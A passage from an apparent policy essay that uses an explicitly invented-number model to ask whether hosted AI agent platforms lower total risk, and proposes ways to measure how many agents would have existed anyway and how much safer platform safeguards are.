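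*The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) describes households that leave family calendars, grocery orders and bill negotiations to Muse, OpenAI's Dots and similar agents. It also cites a security company's measurements of how quickly these products reach workplaces. Muse had accessed corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks, despite a publicly disclosed security flaw. Dots reached 18% of companies in two weeks. One employee trying an agent may be enough for a company to be counted, so the figures show how widely the agents have spread but very little about how much work they do.

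Hardly any of these people would have rented a server and installed OpenClaw, so nearly all of their agents would not otherwise exist. Each one may do less harm than a company's agent that can access a customer database, but there are millions of them, and many can read their owner's mail or spend their owner's money.

### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how these flows combine. All of its numbers are invented. Begin with 1,000 agents, all outside the platforms, and give each a risk of 1, so that total risk is 1,000. A platform then opens, with three effects:

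- 400 of the existing agents move to it.
- People build 1,600 new agents on it.
- Published code and know-how from the platform lead to 100 more agents outside.

The platform now has 2,000 agents, and 700 remain outside. If its safeguards cut the risk of each agent inside to 0.25, compared with 1 for each agent outside, the inside agents contribute 500 and the outside ones 700. Total risk has risen from 1,000 to 1,200, although 74% of all agents are now inside the safeguards, a figure the developer could truthfully publish as a success. Total risk would fall below 1,000 only if the risk of each agent inside were less than 0.15.

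This calculation compares the risk before and after the platform opened, but the number of agents was already growing. Suppose people would have built the same 1,600 agents without the platform, with a risk of 1 each. There would then have been 2,600 agents with a total risk of 2,600, and the platform would have cut that risk by more than half.

| Case | Agents outside | Agents inside | Total risk |
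|---|---|---|---|
| Before the platform | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| With the platform | 700 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| No platform, and nobody builds the 1,600 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| No platform, and people build all 1,600 anyway | 2,600 | 0 | 2,600 |

The truth is likely to be somewhere between the last two rows. Let *f* be the share of the 1,600 that people would have built anyway, and *r* the risk of an agent inside:

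```
total risk with the platform     =    700 + 2,000 × r
total risk without the platform  =  1,000 + 1,600 × f
```

With *r* at 0.25, the two totals are equal when *f* is 12.5%, so the platform reduces risk if people would have built more than 200 of the 1,600 agents without it. The break-even share rises to about 44%, or 700 agents, if the safeguards only halve the risk, and to 75% if they cut it by a quarter. If the safeguards do nothing, the platform always increases risk, because of the 100 extra agents outside.

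So two people who accept the same safety results could disagree completely about the platform if one thinks the new builders would have built agents without it and the other doesn't.

### How many would exist anyway

The share of agents that would have been built without the platforms is probably high among experienced builders. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had already written their own harness, and framework use doubled before Managed Agents opened. The share is harder to guess for employees like those at ABC Legal, who were already automating things but might have stopped at simple scheduled tasks. It must be close to zero for Muse's users. A single figure for all agents would hide these differences, and consumers would dominate it because there are so many of them.

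A platform may also lead a company to build its agent a year earlier than it otherwise would have. That company counts as a new builder for the first year, and after that as one that would have built an agent anyway. For such companies, the platform could add risk at first and reduce it later.

The answer also depends on whether one is judging a single developer's decision or the decisions of all the developers together. If OpenAI had never launched Dots, many of its users would have chosen Muse, so counting Dots users overstates how many agents the launch added. If no large company had offered a personal agent, most of these people would have none. A developer may therefore be right to think that its own product makes little difference, even though the developers together create most of the growth.

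A developer could directly measure what share of its platform's agents would have existed anyway by admitting customers at random. Anthropic already decides who may join the private beta of self-hosted Managed Agents, and a new product often has more applicants than places. If 100 admitted applicants built 80 agents, while 100 who had to wait built 60 by other means, about three quarters of the agents on the platform would have existed anyway. Researchers would need to record where the second group built its agents, because those on a rival developer's platform would already be under that developer's safeguards.

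Asking new customers where their agent ran before would be cheaper and would give a good count of the agents that moved. But people are poor judges of what they would have done without a product.

Anthropic's change to its subscriptions in April 2026 offers a partial test, because it made OpenClaw much more expensive for one group of users on a known date. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who faced costs of $25 to $50 a day found them unacceptable. In Every's *House Rules for the Agents*, a staff member suggests that outside tools cost Anthropic more to serve, because even a small change to the earlier conversation forces it to reprocess the whole text. Anthropic could find out how many of the affected subscribers moved to Claude Code and how many paid the higher price, but it would have more trouble finding those who took their agent to another company's model.

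That would show how readily existing agents move when the price changes. It would show little about people who had never had an agent, so it can't replace the random test.

### How much safer the inside is

Too little is known about the safeguards to estimate *r*. Running one model in several harnesses would provide part of the estimate, but the rest depends on what people do with their agents. A simple comparison of accidents could mislead, because Amplify Partners found that write access has grown. An agent on a platform in 2026 may be doing more dangerous work than an outside agent did in 2025, so it could have more accidents even if the platform is safer.

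A fairer comparison would follow the same company before and after it moved to a platform and count incidents for agents with similar access. The company Every could do this, but one company has too few serious incidents to reveal much, so researchers would need hundreds of companies. Cyber insurers might be able to help if they asked about agents in their claims forms, because they have customers both on and off the platforms, while the developers see only those on them.

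### Builders who avoid the platforms

The model also assigns every outside agent the same risk. But a few builders may account for much of that risk, and they have good reasons to avoid a company that logs what they do.

Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that 20 of the original 1,000 agents belong to dangerous builders and have a risk of 25.5 each, while the other 980 have a risk of 0.5 each. The total is still 1,000. The platform cuts an ordinary agent's risk by three quarters, to 0.125, but none of the 20 moves to it. If all the other flows stay the same, total risk rises to 1,100.

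The platform now does less harm if nobody would have built the new agents anyway, because ordinary agents are less risky than in the first version of the model. If people would have built them all, the platform also does less good, cutting total risk by 39% instead of 54%. The 20 dangerous agents contribute 510 to the total whatever the platform does, so even perfect safeguards on the platform would leave about half of the original risk.

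The 100 agents built from published know-how matter more in this version. Four agents are too few to show up in any adoption survey, but if four of these belong to dangerous builders, total risk goes back up to 1,200.

Dangerous builders may not stay away. The extortionist and the state-backed group that Anthropic caught in 2025 both used Claude Code, presumably because it was good at the work. But Anthropic could only catch people who used its models, so its cases can't show how many others chose to run an open model on their own machines.

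Careful organizations also have reasons to stay off the platforms. Some can't let another company store their data, and United Nations University has its own model server. The platforms appeal to people who don't want to think about credentials and sandboxes, some of whom would have been careless builders. If these people join while careful organizations stay away, agents on the platforms could have a worse record than agents elsewhere, yet still be safer than what the same people would have built outside the platforms.

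Developers could clear up part of this by publishing how many of the accounts they ban used a hosted runtime, a kit, a finished product or a plain API, along with the number of customers using each. Evidence about everyone else has to come from victims and the firms that investigate break-ins. These firms sometimes recover the attackers' software and could record which harness and model it used. If most serious cases involved open models and home-made harnesses, the platforms would have little effect on the worst risks, however many ordinary agents they absorbed. The platforms' ability to attract and identify customers would matter more if most cases involved the developers' models.
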